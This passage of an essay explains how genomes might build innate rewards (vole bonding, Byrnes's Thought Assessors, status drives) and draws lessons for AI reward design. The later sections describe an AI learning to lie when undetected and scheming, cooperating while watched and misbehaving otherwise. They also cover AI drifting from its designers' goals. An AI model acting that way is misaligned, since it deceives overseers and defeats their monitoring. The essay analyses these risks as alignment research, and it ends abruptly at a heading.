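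In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to add extra copies of the gene for this receptor to that region in male meadow voles. After time with a female, these males spent more time huddled with her than with a stranger, as prairie voles do. Changing one gene's activity in one region was enough to produce this preference. The males must already have been able to recognise a particular female and to find something about her rewarding. The extra receptors apparently linked recognition to reward, so no gene has to specify the partner.

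Oxytocin seemed to play a similar part, especially in females, because drugs that block its receptor had prevented prairie voles from forming pairs. But in 2023, Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues bred prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptor, and both males and females still formed pairs and rejected strangers. The females could also give birth and nurse, although fewer of their pups survived to weaning.

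One explanation is that voles that lack the receptor from conception develop another way to bond, perhaps with more help from vasopressin, whereas a drug blocks the receptor in an adult brain that relies on it. The drugs may also have affected more than their intended target. Later work from Annaliese Beery's laboratory suggests that the receptor still matters. Voles without it took up to a week to prefer a familiar companion of the same sex, compared with about a day for ordinary voles.

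The experiments suggest that several systems contribute to the reward for pair bonding, and don't support the idea of a single gene for it. They also suggest that selection can adjust the reward by changing how strongly one brain region responds to an existing signal. This is probably the simplest kind of change a genome can make to a reward, and it affects the reward's strength much more directly than what the reward is for.

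### Turner's argument about learned concepts

All of these triggers are things the body can sense fairly directly, such as sugar, touch or an expanding shadow. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this is no accident. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The cortex starts out random in its fine detail, so nobody could predict which neurons will come to represent an idea such as death.
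2. To hardwire a reaction to an idea, the genome would have to connect a circuit to those particular neurons.
3. The genome therefore can't build a circuit that is active when, and only when, a person thinks about death.
4. Signals from the senses arrive at predictable places, so the genome can build detectors for those.

If Turner is right, people have no hardwired fear of the idea of death, and no hardwired reaction to the thought of being cheated or gaining power. They would have to learn such attitudes from simpler rewards. Turner compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees but can't tell, before training, where in the network the concept of a tree will form.

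If the concept forms in roughly the same place in everyone, a circuit could find it by its position relative to, say, the areas for vision. Turner cites people born blind as evidence against this. Much of their visual cortex takes on other work, so a circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place should miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. This evidence is suggestive, but nobody knows whether the change in layout is large enough to mislead such a circuit. Turner put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting thoughts of this kind at 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3.

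### Miller's objection

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected to this argument. If genes could shape only what they could first locate, he argued, there would be no spines, hearts or retinas either. Genetic variants produce slightly different bodies, and the variants that work better spread. No step requires inspecting a finished organ and working out how to build it. The genetic recipe for a finger involves thousands of interacting genes and is nearly impossible for a person to follow, so our inability to imagine a recipe for fear of death is no evidence against one.

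*The Genomic Code* (2024) treats the genome as a compressed model that each new organism unpacks as it develops. It argues that such an indirect code evolves more easily than a direct description of the body would.

But Turner's argument is about development, and he accepts that selection can favour animals that avoid dying. A retina forms in a predictable place through signals between cells, before the embryo has seen anything, whereas the idea of death forms years after birth, if a child learns it, and varies between cultures. Byrnes, whose account of the cortex Turner relies on, illustrates the point with invented neuron numbers. He argues that it isn't plausible that neurons 89,642 and 976,387 represent death in everybody, so any innate fear of death must develop indirectly, with learning involved.

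Miller also pointed out that animals reliably respond to predators, mates, kin and dangers, which suggests to him that the details of brain wiring hardly limit what can evolve. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that face backwards and help them notice predators. Turner replied that we would see successes like these whether or not the limit existed, because failures are hard to notice. Suppose frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is deadly, but their senses can't detect any sign of it. Selection might never give frogs an inborn fear of it, and a biologist studying the frogs' other adaptations would probably not notice that this fear was missing.

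The spider's eyes also fit Turner's view quite well, since they are sensory detectors. When Miller says animals have evolved a fear of death, he means that they avoid things that kill them, which Turner doesn't dispute. By the end of their exchange, the two agreed on most points.

Their remaining disagreement is about how closely genes can control abstract values. Miller stresses that many attitudes are partly heritable and that heritability often increases with age. Byrnes finds this unsurprising because people with similar innate rewards may gradually find similar friends, jobs and beliefs, but take years to come across the options. A better test, which a reader proposed to Turner, would be to look for a gene that changes only one abstract attitude, such as interest in power. Such a gene would be hard to explain through simple triggers, unlike one that also affected boldness or sensitivity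 to faces.

But Turner's fourth step may be too narrow. Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected that animals were regulating hunger, temperature and danger long before mammals had a cortex. Those older systems compute useful summaries, which the cortex receives as feelings from inside the body. A genome can therefore attach rewards to states such as hunger or alarm, which are richer than raw sights and sounds. Byrnes's proposed trigger for play, a mixture of alarm and safety, is one such state. Turner agreed that his essay should have said more about these older systems, but he doubted that they give the genome access to ideas as abstract as death.

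Genes can probably attach a reward directly to anything the senses or the older parts of the brain already signal, but not to a concept the cortex has yet to learn. They may still attach a reward to such a concept indirectly, for instance through Byrnes's Thought Assessors.

### Rewards that switch on with age

Encoding a schedule takes very little genetic information, because the body already needs a clock to grow. Play in rats rises and falls with age however they are reared, and it could run on that clock. A designer would have to add only a few numbers to set the schedule.

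Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 15 numbers to describe a reward schedule. The learners lived in small grid worlds like Metoyer's and could get extra rewards for making something change, visiting unfamiliar situations and being near the goal. Five numbers for each reward set how its size rose and fell over training, and four search algorithms looked for the best schedule.

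On the first task, the evolved schedules scored between 0.67 and 0.74 on average, compared with 0.67 for the task reward alone. The difference could be mostly luck, because each had ten runs and there was no significance test. On the second task, one algorithm's schedule did slightly better than the task reward alone, and the schedules from two others failed completely in seven runs out of ten. A handmade schedule rewarded causing effects first, then novelty, then closeness to the goal, which is the order Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba attributes to human development. It scored zero on both tasks. All the evolved schedules began with novelty.

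Three equal rewards that never changed also scored zero, so the handmade schedule may have failed because its rewards were too large or the wrong kind, rather than because of their order. The experiment therefore doesn't show that human development has the order wrong, but it does illustrate that a badly chosen schedule can be worse than no extra reward.

Puberty is a more impressive example of timing. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, points out that sexual desire appears after a decade or more of learning that evolution had no control over. By then the brain has changed enormously, and each child has learned different things about different people. Yet nearly everyone develops the desire, usually for partners with whom they could have children.

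The switch that starts puberty is fairly well understood. Neurons in the hypothalamus trigger a chain of hormones, which act on cells with the right receptors throughout the brain and body. In 2003 two research groups found that people with faulty copies of a single gene, now called KISS1R, don't go through puberty without treatment. A genome can therefore build a circuit early, leave it nearly inactive for years, and then turn it on with a chemical signal that doesn't depend on what the brain has learned since.

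Millidge also argues that trial and error can't explain the desire, because people want sex before they have had any, and often still want it after a bad first experience. That counts against the simplest explanation, in which someone has sex by chance and finds it rewarding. But teenagers have heard about sex from others, and they may already have found it rewarding to look at someone or stand close to them. The desire may also begin less suddenly than he suggests. In 1996 Martha McClintock and Gilbert Herdt reviewed studies in which adults recalled their first sexual attraction, and the average age was about ten, before most of the visible changes of puberty.

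His other observation is that people get sexual desire without the skill to act on it, and have to learn courtship and sex much as they learn anything else. He infers that the drive must contain far less information than the skills it leads to, which would explain how it fits in the genome. Hormones can explain why the desire begins at twelve or thirteen, but not how it settles on one particular classmate, since no inherited detector could be specific to that person.

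## Connecting innate rewards to concepts learned later

Shame raises the same problem as a teenager's interest in one particular classmate. In Asterisk, Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He thinks much of the shame he would feel would come from a negative reward signal in his steering subsystem. But the thought behind the shame contains concepts he had to learn, such as "scientist" and "admire". He gave Patel a more personal example, in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun hears him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast, a situation for which none of Marblestone's ancestors needed a circuit.

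Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and founder of Safe Superintelligence, had raised the general question on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He finds it easy to see how evolution made people want food that smells good, because a smell is a chemical and the genome can connect a smell sensor to dopamine neurons. But there is no sensor for good standing in society, and much of the brain has to work together to judge it. "I'm unaware of a good hypothesis for how it's done," he said. He had considered the idea that the genome rewards activity at a fixed place in the cortex, but rejected it because some children lose half of their brain to surgery and still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

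The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols in a thinking system connect to what they stand for. Byrnes describes his version of it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 2024 essay whose preprint he was still revising in May 2026. In his view, learned concepts carry no labels that the steering subsystem could read, and their location in the cortex isn't enough to tell them apart. For example, you might react very differently to hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute than to hearing that Fang does, even though both thoughts use the same kinds of data.

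Turner argued that a genome can't locate such a concept in advance. Byrnes replied that it doesn't have to, because the brain can find the concept by learning.

### How the word "spider" comes to cause a flinch

Byrnes's main example is a fear of spiders. A brainstem circuit detects something like a small dark shape moving fast and triggers a flinch. The circuit isn't specific to spiders, so a centipede sets it off, and it may miss a motionless spider. Meanwhile, the cortex learns what spiders are, as it learns about everything else. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the flinch from the concepts active in the cortex. Once it predicts well, its output can cause the flinch by itself.

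A simplified version has four steps. Every concept has a weight, which starts at zero.

1. Add up the weights of the concepts that the person is attending to. The total is the predicted flinch.
2. If the inborn detector is active, flinch at full strength, which is 1. If the person has looked and the detector has stayed silent, the correct flinch is 0. If the person can't tell yet, flinch as strongly as predicted.
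3. Send the learner a negative reward as large as the flinch.
4. If the detector has settled the matter, subtract the prediction from the correct flinch. Add half of this error to the weight of every attended concept. Otherwise change nothing.

Here is the algorithm at work in a child, with invented events:

| Trial | Concepts attended to | What happens | Prediction | Error | Spider weight | Cellar weight | Kitchen weight |
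|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spider, cellar | A spider runs past | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Cellar | Nothing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | Spider, kitchen | A spider runs past | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Cellar | Nothing | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Kitchen | Nothing | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 6 | Spider | Her brother says there is one behind her | 0.75 | None yet | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

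In the sixth trial the child flinches at three quarters of full strength, although the detector has detected nothing and doesn't respond to speech. She flinches because the word activated the spider concept, which already had a large weight. If she turns round and finds that her brother was lying, the error is −0.75 and the weight of "spider" falls to 0.375.

The same thing can happen before she acts. If she considers reaching into a box where she expects a spider, her plan contains the spider concept, so the steering subsystem applies a penalty of 0.75 and she will probably drop the plan. The subsystem does this without having any concept of a spider.

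The arithmetic in the fourth step is close to a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to explain how animals learn that a bell predicts a shock. It also resembles the error in the wrestling example, where the learner had a single value that predicted reward. Byrnes instead proposes a Thought Assessor for each of many steering signals, perhaps hundreds or thousands, including goosebumps, tears and the taste of salt. An animal with only a single value could know that something bad was coming, but not whether to flinch, gag or run.

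### Why the fear doesn't attach to everything

In the first trial, the cellar gained as much weight as the spider. Byrnes relies partly on attention to limit such mistakes. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of their vision. If the assessor learned from whatever was in the cortex at that moment, the person would learn to fear Swift. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by pulling the person's eyes and thoughts towards the spider. He also thinks the assessor learns only while the person is attending to what they see. Imagining a spider can therefore cause a shudder without changing any weights.

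In an exchange with Byrnes below the essay, a critic argued that this wasn't selective enough. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike, the person will be looking at the bike too, but people don't usually become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes conceded the point about attention, but replied that the person probably does learn a weak link between the bike and fear. After one encounter the effect might be too weak to notice, but five spiders on five bikes would make it obvious, and seeing bikes without spiders would gradually remove it. The same applies to the cellar in the table. The reply is reasonable, though it implies that people have many faint fears that nobody would notice without measuring them.

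### A program that learned to recognise hands and gaze

An earlier computer model shows that a crude detector can be used to learn a much richer concept. In *From Simple Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012) wanted to explain how infants learn to recognise hands, which are small and constantly change shape. They gave a program one innate cue, a "mover" event, in which a moving part of the image touches a still part and makes it move or change. The program could detect these events without identifying either part.

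Harari's thesis, *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition* (2018), compares this cue with others on videos of people walking about and handling objects:

| Cue | Share of the 2,500 best candidates that were hands |
|---|---|
| Mover events, with tracking | 64.7% |
| Sudden changes in both space and time | 38.1% |
| Any motion | 16.8% |
| Patches typical of images of people | 1.76% |
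| Visually striking regions | 0.48% |
| Anything that looks like an object | 0.2% |

A detector trained on the mover events was right in 97 per cent of its most confident detections, but these included only 2 per cent of all the hands, mostly ones that were grasping something. The program then improved without human labels by following each hand for up to two seconds to see what other shapes it took, and by learning where hands usually are relative to a face. It used familiar arm positions to recognise new hand shapes, and familiar hand shapes to learn new arm positions. After three rounds, it could reliably detect hands in 81 per cent of the positions where they appeared, up from 22 per cent. By then it was almost as good as a detector trained on hands that people had marked.

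Infants could also learn about hands by watching their own. Harari tested this by training a detector on two adults' own hands, filmed by cameras mounted beside their heads. It was only about 15 per cent accurate at the setting where the mover-trained detector was 97 per cent accurate.

The program next used mover events to learn to tell where people were looking. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so at each event the program stored a picture of the face and the direction from the face to the point of contact. The training films showed eight people picking things up and putting them down, and contained 887 mover events. Ullman's slides for CBMM, a research centre based at MIT, describe a test on 700 images in which the program always judged the gaze of a person it had not trained on. It was nearly as accurate as adults, although it mainly used the direction of the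 head rather than the eyes.

Infants seem to pay attention to hands and gaze in ways that would help with this kind of learning. Research reviewed in *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* found that young children looked at hands more when the people in a video were doing more complicated things with them. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* tested a prediction based on a robot that had learned to follow gaze by simple association. Infants, like the robot, followed horizontal and vertical gaze with different accuracy. Theories in which infants start with an understanding of shared attention don't predict that difference.

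The model leaves out a good deal. It came with a ready-made face detector, and most of the films showed someone handling objects in front of a fixed camera. It also learned only to recognise hands and gaze, so it supports the part of Byrnes's theory in which an innate signal picks out a learned concept, but not the part in which that concept then triggers a reward.

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, studied how an early concept can help with learning a later one. They trained two networks to predict an actor's movements. The actor approached one of two objects, which then swapped places. Animate actors, such as people, followed the object, while inanimate ones, such as suitcases, went back to the same place. One network also received the label "animate" or "inanimate", with no explanation of what it meant.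 After 320 examples, the network with labels predicted every movement correctly, compared with about 80 per cent for the other network. With unfamiliar actors, the scores were 100 and 65 per cent. The perfect scores aren't surprising, because the label nearly determined the answer. The other network's result is more informative, because an actor's type always determined its behaviour and the network still didn't fully learn this.

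### From spiders to shame

Shame is harder to explain than a fear of spiders because another person's opinion has no simple visual cue like a spider's small dark shape. To solve this, Byrnes proposes that people use their own feelings to interpret someone else's.

Suppose your boss, Zoe, frowns at you. Long before you met her, one of your Thought Assessors learned that your concept of displeasure goes with real displeasure in your steering subsystem, which gave the steering subsystem a way to read that concept. Seeing Zoe's face activates an inborn detector for other people, which briefly turns your attention away from your own body. For a fraction of a second, your concept of displeasure no longer has to match how you feel, and Zoe's frown can activate it. The assessor responds as usual, but because the detector for people is also active, the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as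 Zoe's. Learning pauses during that moment, so this false signal doesn't retrain the assessor.

Byrnes then proposes a circuit that turns her feeling into a reward for you. As a rough formula:

reward = importance × (1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy) × the other person's apparent pleasure

Importance here means physical arousal, which rises when a lot seems to depend on an encounter. If an admired scientist's importance is 0.9 and her displeasure is −0.5, multiplying them gives a reward of −0.45 for her frown. The same frown from a stranger with an importance of 0.1 gives −0.05. An enemy's displeasure is rewarding, which would explain spite.

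The circuit described so far produces sympathy. It responds most strongly when someone turns to face you, makes eye contact or says hello. The other person is usually thinking about you at those moments, so you would learn to want people to feel pleased *when they think about you*, which is close to wanting them to like or admire you. Further assessors could then learn to predict the reward, so that just imagining the scientist hearing your mistake would be unpleasant.

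Byrnes is nearly certain about the inborn detectors and the basic learned predictors, fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings, and much less sure about this particular circuit. He thinks an obvious alternative, inborn reactions to facial expressions, is unlikely to be the main explanation because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. This also limits his own theory, because if blind people develop the same drive, eye contact can't be essential and voices and touch would have to be enough.

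### What in the brain supports or strains the theory

The best evidence concerns fear. Byrnes places many Thought Assessors in the amygdala and expects them to receive teaching signals from the steering subsystem. In 2010 Joshua Johansen, Hugh Blair and colleagues found evidence of a very similar signal in rats learning that a sound predicted a shock. Neurons in the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region that also responds to play, reacted less to a shock when the rat expected it. Switching off the periaqueductal grey weakened the amygdala's response to shocks and impaired learning. The periaqueductal grey therefore seems to help send the amygdala an error signal.

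A verbal warning can also activate the amygdala. In 2001, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues told volunteers that they might get a shock whenever they saw a square of a certain colour. Nobody received one, but the left amygdala still responded more to that square. This is similar to the child's sixth trial, although a brain scan can't show which neurons made the prediction.

People with damage to both amygdalas provide mixed evidence. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that three of them panicked when they breathed air high in carbon dioxide. An inborn alarm can evidently work without the amygdala, as the theory requires. But one of the three, S.M., had earlier shown curiosity rather than fear around live snakes and spiders in a pet shop. If her brainstem had its own spider detector, she should still have reacted to the spiders. Perhaps the animals moved too slowly, or the detector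 in people is too weak to cause fear by itself.

The amygdala also doesn't belong entirely to the learning subsystem. In 2014 Cory Root, Richard Axel and colleagues found that mice needed one part of the amygdala for their innate reactions to smells. Some of its connections must therefore carry information that the mice didn't have to learn.

Another difficulty is that the neurons representing a concept may change after a Thought Assessor has learned to respond to them. A reader of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety* pointed out that a parent goes on loving a child whose appearance changes completely, while the parent's own brain keeps changing too. An assessor that stopped learning would become less accurate over time. Byrnes, replying to a different question, has argued that the brain's representations of concepts must be fairly stable after early childhood, because adults can recall events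 from decades ago. But in a 2021 study, Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues recorded from the smell cortex of mice for about a month. The neurons that responded to a smell changed so much that a decoder trained on the first day performed close to chance by the end. The change was slower for smells the mice encountered every day. A Thought Assessor could probably adjust to such changes if it were corrected often, but that is harder to believe for a fear of spiders that lasts for years without another encounter.

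Marblestone grants that the theory's details are far from validated. He expects that testing them without a better map of the brain would mean searching without much idea of where to look, and that the necessary mapping projects would take more than a few years. Byrnes doesn't yet know where the proposed signal for "thinking of another person" is. His best guess is the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, where Dulac's laboratory found the isolation and reunion neurons in mice. But those neurons respond strongly to touch, and nobody has shown that a thought can activate them.

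### An experiment that could refute it

The theory predicts that an animal whose innate reaction is normal still won't learn to react to new triggers if the teaching signal never arrives. Mice run from an expanding dark disc without learning to. An experimenter could play a sound before each disc and, in half the mice, block only the signal from the escape circuit to the amygdala and other likely sites. The mice with the blocked signal should still run from the disc but never learn to run from the sound. If they learned as quickly as the others, Byrnes would be wrong about how this reaction spreads to new triggers, unless the signal had another route.

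In the equally important reverse experiment, the experimenter would switch on the teaching signal whenever the mice heard a harmless sound, and the mice should start to run from it. Blocking the signal for escape should also affect only escape. If the same sound predicted both a disc and a drop of sugar water, the mice should still lick in anticipation. If blocking the signal removed both reactions, that would suggest one general predictor instead of many separate ones.

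These experiments would test the theory for fear but not for shame. Byrnes says social instincts can respond directly only to what another individual seems to feel, not to what it sees or thinks. It would be evidence against this claim if a group of cells in the hypothalamus responded to what a companion could see while the companion's apparent feelings stayed the same. He suggests looking for the relevant cells by finding the brainstem's face detector and following its connections. A complete wiring map of the mouse brain would make this much easier, and he thinks one is possible within years rather than decades.

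### Do people want status, or do they want others to admire them?

The desire for status is a good test of the theory because status seems like the kind of abstract idea that a genome can't specify. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, thinks evolution made people want it anyway. In his view, people reliably develop an intuitive concept of status as they grow up, and evolution connected that concept to their ability to plan.

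Tyre's best evidence is that the desire for status is flexible. Signs of status include money, technical skill, military success and scientific citations, and they differ between cultures. People spend decades working towards prestige in careers that didn't exist a century ago. They also compete for reputation on internet forums where they never see each other's faces, so they can't simply be responding to particular looks or gestures. Tyre contrasts this with men's sexual preferences, which seem tied to visible features. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile usually still finds her attractive. If the desire for status were tied to a few ancient signs in the same way, it should not have transferred to modern careers.

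Byrnes agrees that people pursue these things with long and careful plans, but he doesn't think they need a concept of status to do so. Suppose Bob wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams at dinner of becoming a film star. An observer might say Bob wants status both times, but Bob's brain may contain only two imagined futures, each of which the steering subsystem marks as desirable because people in it admire him. Similarly, someone could plan to get meat one day and vegetables another without a general concept of eating.

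Byrnes adds a drive to feel feared, which would lead people to seek dominance. The behavior that observers call status-seeking would then come from at least two drives. This fits a 2013 study by Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues, which found that people in groups of strangers working on a task could gain influence either by seeming skilled and worth respecting or by being intimidating. But the study doesn't prove that there are two drives, because someone who wanted only rank could use either method.

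Byrnes's strongest behavioural evidence comes from cases where pride and status conflict. Some people stand up for a principle even though they expect everyone around them to despise them for it. Byrnes explains this as the drive for approval extended to an imagined audience, or to a person's own view of themselves. Tyre could reply that these people hope for status later or in another group. That reply shows a weakness in explanations based on status, which can account for almost any choice after the fact. For example, status could explain why a man sees his friends or why he works late, because he could gain it among his friends or at the office.

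Tyre's evidence shows that any explanation has to allow for a very flexible desire, but it doesn't show that status itself is the target. Byrnes's theory also allows for flexibility, because a Thought Assessor can attach admiration to whatever predicts it, including points on a forum. It also explains how a genome could do this, which Tyre's doesn't. But much of the disagreement depends on how status is defined. In a 2015 review, Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive, and they defined status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. Byrnes could accept most of that. Both men could even be partly right. If a child's concept of status were the best predictor of admiration, Byrnes's mechanism would give that concept a large weight, and the child might grow up wanting status itself.

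To test the two views against each other, an experimenter would have to separate rank from admiration before people had learned to connect them. Children could play a new game in which they earn two kinds of badge. A red badge gives its owner a higher rank, which a computer enforces and nobody else cares about. A blue badge gives no rank, but the other players are visibly pleased with whoever earns it. Both come with the same prizes, and nobody has any reason to fear the owner of either. If Tyre is right, children should want the red badge once they understand what rank means. Byrnes would expect them to work harder for the blue one, and to want the red one only if it started to bring admiration too. Adults would be poor subjects because, after years of seeing rank and admiration go together, they might want the red badge on either theory.

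## Checking what the learner ends up wanting, in animals and in AI

A reward circuit can spread because it helps animals breed, but an animal comes to want whatever sets the circuit off. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes calls such a want a desire, which he defines as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. Whichever badge the children preferred, none of them would be working for it in order to leave more descendants. Adults still play cards and visit old friends, and few of them do so to have more grandchildren.

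Rewards don't always match what improves fitness, and people don't always want what would be rewarded. An artificial sweetener triggers a reward signal without supplying the energy that made sweetness worth rewarding. Someone who refuses an addictive drug doesn't want something that would produce a very strong reward signal. Byrnes points out that some people addicted to opioids even take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects, so they act on their learned values against their reward function.

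AI researchers have names for both gaps. In specification gaming, a learner collects reward for something its designer didn't intend, as the cyclist did by riding in circles. In goal misgeneralization, a learner's desires stop matching its rewards when it enters a new situation.

### A check for means that have become ends

One way to check is to look at cases where people know that something has no evolutionary benefit but still get an innate reward from it. If they wanted it only as a step towards having offspring, they should lose interest. The check also works in reverse, because an act that would greatly increase fitness but brings no innate reward should attract few people.

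| Case | Benefit to fitness | Innate reward | Do people want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drink with artificial sweetener | No energy | Yes, for the taste | Yes |
| Sex with contraception | No child, though it may hold a couple together | Yes | Yes |
| Raising an unrelated adopted child | Little or none | Probably, for looking after a child | Some people go to great expense for it |
| Donating sperm or eggs as often as possible | Potentially enormous | None known | Very few do |

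Sperm donation is the most telling case. *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, a post on the blog Dynomight, mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children, far more than an ordinary way of life would produce. Yet most people who hear about this aren't tempted to donate. The blogger also suspected that a wish for status or friendship had motivated the post, and found that knowing this reduced the wish by "essentially zero".

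Sex with contraception can still help two people stay together and raise the children they already have, so it is a weaker case than it looks. Friendship is even harder to test because friends remain useful. In Byrnes's theory, a desire fades if its reward stops, even if the benefit continues. Someone who no longer enjoyed a friend's company should gradually stop seeking it, even if the friend was still as useful.

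Wanting what triggers a reward is also different from wanting the reward signal. One reader of the Dynomight post remarked that most people would happily eat sweets with no calories, but that a pill giving the feelings of parenthood without a child sounds deeply wrong. Byrnes's definition could explain the reaction to the pill, because the concept active before the reward was the child, and few parents have any concept of the signal in their own brains.

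### The dispute about contraception

Yudkowsky draws a warning from the human case. He included it in a list, published in 2022, of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection shaped human minds by a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The minds it produced had desires that led to fitness in ancestral conditions, but no desire for fitness itself.
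3. Human intelligence then produced new technology, including contraception, much faster than selection could adjust the desires.
4. People kept the desires, which no longer led so reliably to offspring.

A mind that does what its training favoured may stop doing so once it is clever enough to change its circumstances, and an AI could abandon its designers' goals in the same way.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, replied in 2023 that this misdescribes selection:

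1. Selection favours particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.
2. The traits it favours change whenever the environment does.
3. Fitness was therefore never a fixed target that selection could have trained a mind to pursue.
4. Selection did favour wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to care for them, and people still want all three.

Conclusion: evolved desires have lasted well, and an AI trained towards one constant goal might keep it even more reliably.

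Sotala illustrates his first step with a breeder who owns 100 peppered moths and prefers light ones. The breeder lets all the light moths breed, but only some of the others. In one generation, 120 copies of the gene for lightness become 5,400, and 80 copies of the gene for darkness become 2,600, so the genes' fitness is 45 and 32.5 respectively. The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the fitness values only measure how strong that selection was. In English cities, soot once made dark moths harder for birds to see, so selection favoured darkness until the air became cleaner and light moths spread again.

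He also denies that contraception was such a break with the past. Parents have always been able to limit their families by neglecting or killing infants, so people must have long had a separate desire to keep children alive. In fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia reported in 1984, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, tend to want fewer of them than farmers, who can put them to work. On this account, modern families are small because people still weigh several desires in the old way, but in new conditions. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 78 per cent of people had children or wanted them.

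Leo Gao, an AI alignment researcher, accepted nearly all of these facts but not the conclusion. As he understands the warning, it requires only that the same desires have different consequences in a new world, not that the old desires disappear. He also thought the breeder was a poor model of nature. Dark moths spread because they survived better, and light moths later spread for the same reason, so it is more accurate to say that selection favours survival and reproduction than that it favours any colour.

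In reply, Sotala agreed that a learner's goals may drift away from the purpose of its training, but he denied that human history gives a strong reason to expect the drift to be drastic.

The Dynomight post tries to measure the drift by scoring how well people still pursue seven goals that would have helped their ancestors reproduce, such as staying safe, making friends and raising children. The goals come from a list that the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues published in 2010. The scores, which the blogger admits to making up, average 8.2 out of 10, with 10 for status, 7 for parenting and 6 for friendship. The method is also biased towards success, because the list contains only goals that psychologists can still observe in people. It is still useful to look at the goals separately from overall fitness. People pursue the goals fairly well, but doing so no longer maximizes their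 fitness, as the neglect of sperm donation shows.

A designer who wants a learner to care about children can take some encouragement from humans, because selection directly favoured such care and people still provide it. But a designer who rewards caring for children to get as many descendants as possible should expect disappointment. The blogger adds that culture keeps the human birth rate higher than genes alone would, since parents pass on the value they place on children. Artificial learners that influenced one another might spread different values.

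### Byrnes's call for reward function design

If rewards shape what a learner ends up wanting, how to choose them ought to be a major subject. Byrnes argued in 2025 that this subject barely exists and called for a field of reward function design. He wrote that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. Neuroscientists who work on AI also neglect the question. Yet a tiny change to the reward can greatly change what a program learns. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, becomes expert at winning if a win brings 1 and a loss −1, but it would become just as expert at losing if the signs were swapped.

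One of his examples shows why a sensible-looking reward can fail. A programmer who wants an honest AI might try to subtract 1 from its reward for every lie. But the program can subtract only for lies it detects, so the learner loses 1 for getting caught. Suppose a lie gains the learner 0.3 and the program detects half of all lies. A learner that lies at random then loses 0.2 per lie on average, so it becomes more honest. A cleverer learner that can tell which lies will escape detection still gains 0.3 from each of those.

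Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the learner visibly does. He expects a powerful AI trained with such rewards to scheme, cooperating while watched and misbehaving when it could get away with it. He proposes instead using rewards that depend partly on what the learner is thinking. Curiosity rewards already do, since they depend on the learner's predictions, and in his theory human social rewards do too, through Thought Assessors.

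A reader suggested that simulations could search for good reward functions, much as Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward for opening boxes. Byrnes had already answered a similar proposal, saying that having 100 adjustable settings doesn't help if every setting is dangerous. He agreed that trial and error might be needed to set the strength of each drive, but warned that the results might not carry over. For example, an AI could learn compassion in a simulation and then feel it for other AIs but not for people.

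### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) contains Byrnes's most direct attempt to design such a reward. It starts from his proposed circuit for reacting to other people's feelings, which he divides into four kinds of reward:

| How you see the other person | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
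| As a friend or idol | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| As an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Byrnes would leave the two rewards about enemies out of an AI. Sympathy Reward is positive when a friend seems to feel pleasure and negative when the friend seems to suffer. He expects it to produce a general desire for people to feel better. A powerful AI with only this desire might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips.

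Approval Reward has the same form but applies when the friend is thinking about the learner. He expects it to produce pride as well as the wish for admiration. People can get a little of this reward just by imagining how they would look to someone they admire, and he guesses that some do so 10,000 times a day. He thinks this habit produces much of people's honesty, respect for others' preferences and obedience to social norms, and that these motives explain why people don't force happiness on one another.

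Byrnes means the scheme for an emergency in which somebody has already built a powerful brain-like AI that is indifferent to human welfare, efforts to pause AI have failed, and other groups are months or a couple of years behind. He thinks this situation would probably end in human extinction, and he is looking for the least hopeless plan.

### How the two rewards could fail

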